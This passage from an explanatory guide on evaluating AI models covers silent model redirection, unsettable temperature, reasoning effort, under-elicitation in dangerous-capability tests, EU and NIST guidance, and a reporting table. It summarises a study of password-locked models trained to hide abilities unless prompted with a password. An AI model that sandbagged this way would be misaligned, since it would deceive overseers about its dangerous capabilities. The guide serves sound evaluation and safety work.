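A provider can even switch the model without returning an error. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). A script that requests Gemini 3.5 Flash at T = 0 now gets its answers from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature setting.

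Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline some requests, and developers can choose to have those requests retried automatically on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. If that option is on, an evaluator who doesn't check which model replied will grade some answers from an older model as Fable's.

The prompt can change too. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's Responses interface places top-level instructions after the rest of the input. If an evaluator puts the demonstrations and the question in the input, the instructions will follow them, so an old script may not produce the prompt order its author intended.

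### What an evaluator can still do

When a provider doesn't let users change the temperature, an evaluator can still estimate pass@1, pass@k and all-k accuracy by sampling several completions per question at the default setting. These completions come from the same distribution as the replies that users of that interface get. However, the evaluator can't measure the effect of temperature on the model or reproduce an older protocol that used T = 0. This matters less for safety tests, because someone who misuses the model through the same interface can't change the temperature either. That reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose users can choose any settings.

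Repeated measurements also show how noisy a result is when the temperature cannot be set. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how many identical items a model can count before it usually gets the total wrong. They tested the region around this limit five times in each of nine models with no temperature control. For each model, the standard deviation of the limit was between 0.7% and 6% of its value. For two models, they also repeated the search starting from short sequences. The spread was then 5% and 12%, and a single measurement could be 20 to 30% away from the others. Repeating only the last part of a procedure can therefore make a result look less noisy than it is.

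Dai and Fan also compared models with reasoning on and off, using only the 77 pairs in which switching it off had verifiably worked. Other evaluators can check their settings too. If an effort setting works, the average number of output tokens should normally rise with the effort level. To test whether T = 0 takes effect, an evaluator can ask the model 20 times for a random number between 1 and 1,000. Almost all the answers should be the same. If they vary as much as they do at the default temperature, the setting probably has no effect.

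It is best to set effort explicitly, even when the evaluator wants the default. Otherwise, if a new model has a different default, the change shows up only in cost, speed and score. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon as all becoming generally available between 10 and 18 November, yet Carbon has a different default effort from the other two.

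### When weak settings hide a dangerous ability

*Under-elicitation* means a model scores lower than it could because the prompt, tools or other settings are too weak. This makes the model look less useful than it is on an ordinary benchmark, and can make it look safe in a test for dangerous abilities. A working cyberattack proves that the model can produce one with the help it had, but a failure may be due to either the model or the evaluator's setup.

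*Project Naptime*, a 2024 study by Google security researchers Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand, showed how large the gap can be. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark tests whether models can exploit software flaws, and the best published score on its buffer overflow tests was 0.05 out of 1. When Glazunov and Brand gave models of the same generation a debugger and other tools, space to reason and more than one attempt, the top score rose to 1.00. On a second set of tests, of more advanced memory flaws, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

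Several modest improvements can combine into a large one. If a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time at its default effort and 10% of the time at a higher one, 30 independent attempts at the higher effort have a 96% chance of including at least one success. That figure is realistic if the attacker can see immediately whether an attempt has worked, as with breaking into a computer, but it would be misleading for a biological protocol in which each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work.

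A refusal can also look like a lack of ability. The classifiers on Fable 5.2 cover biology, so an outside evaluator who sends it dangerous biology questions will partly be testing the classifiers. To measure what the underlying model knows, the evaluator needs a version without the classifiers, which usually only the developer can provide.

Prompting may not reveal an ability that a model has learned to hide. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password.

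No evaluation can prove that nobody will find better settings, but evaluators can plot the score against the effort spent on elicitation. If the score is still rising at the highest effort tested, it is only a lower bound, and a safety decision should allow for further gains. Evaluators can also overstate what any attacker could get from a model if they choose settings on the test questions or use the answer key to pick the best completion.

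### What official guidance asks for

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, addresses under-elicitation. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm, signatories should use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The methods include more computation during the test, better tools and prompts, and further training. Signatories should at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, as well as the conditions in which people are expected to use the model.

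This makes the right amount of elicitation depend on the threat. A test of whether a model can help amateurs can use simpler prompts and tools than a test of whether it can help a government's hackers. Evaluators still have to judge what each group could do, and that judgement will go out of date as better tools become available.

AISI's elicitation protocol has a similar aim. NIST's draft guidance covers automated benchmarks in general, from choosing objectives to reporting results. An evaluator who follows all this advice may use different settings for a capability test than for a user-facing comparison of the same models.

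Developers sometimes report both single-attempt and multiple-attempt results. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a score of 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. This score was averaged over ten trials, with one attempt at each problem and top-p set to 0.95. Anthropic also reported 79.4% for a method that sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke existing tests and used another model to pick the best of the rest. Because Anthropic described both methods, readers could tell which figure to compare with another company's single-attempt score.

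### What to report

A useful report lets someone else repeat the evaluation, or at least see why they can't. The table lists what it should contain.

| Setting | Value to give | Why it matters | Default to beware of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider or software, and dates | Providers replace models, and software can change scores | Names that redirect to a newer model; automatic retries on another model |
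| Prompt | Full text, m, and how the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations can teach the task or only the format | Inspect Evals adds ten demonstrations on GSM8K |
| Reasoning | Effort level and average output tokens | It can change scores by tens of points | Medium on one model, high on the next |
| Sampling | Temperature, truncation sampler and their order, or "not adjustable" | Bad values cause gibberish or loops | Services that ignore the values; hidden repetition penalties |
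| Output limit | Number of tokens, and the share of completions that reached it | Unfinished answers usually count as wrong | 16 tokens in vLLM |
| Completions | n, and the metric that combines them | The same completions can give very different scores | lm-evaluation-harness scores only the first |
| Grading | Extraction rule or judge, with shares of unreadable answers and refusals | A correct answer can score zero | Inspect leaves unreadable judge verdicts out of the average |
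| Tuning | Number of settings tried per model, and on which questions | The best of many scores is partly luck | Publishing only the best |
| Uncertainty | Standard error, and what it covers | Small gaps may be chance | Treating repeated completions as separate questions |

Publishing the result for each question as well allows others to make paired comparisons, which are much more precise.

Here is a filled-in example for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Fable 5.2 accepts these settings, but the results are invented.

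| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | `claude-fable-5-2` through Anthropic's own interface, 1–2 December 2026; no retries on other models |
| Prompt | m = 0; full text published; asks for a last line with "ANSWER:" and a letter |
| Reasoning | High effort, set explicitly; 5,000 output tokens on average |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and top-k not set |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens, reached by 2 of 792 completions |
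| Completions | n = 4, averaged to estimate pass@1 |
| Grading | Letter on the last "ANSWER:" line; 3 answers unreadable, including the 2 unfinished ones; 8 refusals; all 11 counted as wrong |
| Tuning | None; this was the only prompt tried |
| Score | 92.0%, with a standard error of 1.7 points that includes the choice of questions |
| Score without refusals | 93.0% |
| Cost | About $160 |

The one-point gap between the two scores comes from the eight refusals. Readers may prefer the higher score if they want to measure the model's knowledge of science, or the lower one if they plan to use the model for science questions.

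### A cheap sensitivity check

The checks that take the least work are grading the existing completions with a second extraction method and rerunning the unfinished ones with a higher output limit, both described earlier.

With a little more money, the evaluator can pick 50 of the questions at random and change one setting at a time. For the example above, three changes would be worth trying:

- medium effort instead of high
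- the next level above high
- a reworded prompt with the answer options in a different order

Running two completions per question for each change requires 300 new completions. These would cost about $60 at the example's average length, though the higher effort level would probably increase the cost. The main evaluation already provides four completions per question as the baseline.

A check this small can find only large effects. If the answers are as variable as those in the earlier 30-question exam, the standard error of each difference is

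$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{50 \times 2} + \frac{0.09}{50 \times 4}} = 0.037$$

or 3.7 points, so a change of less than about 7 points could easily be chance. With three comparisons, there is also roughly a one-in-seven chance that at least one will pass that threshold by luck. The evaluator should repeat any surprising result on different questions before acting on it.

An evaluator comparing two models should test both with the same changes to see whether the gap between them remains. If a reworded prompt raises one model's score by 12 points and leaves the other's unchanged, the original ranking depended on the wording, and the evaluator should publish the results for both wordings. For open-weight models, a lower temperature can replace one of the effort levels.
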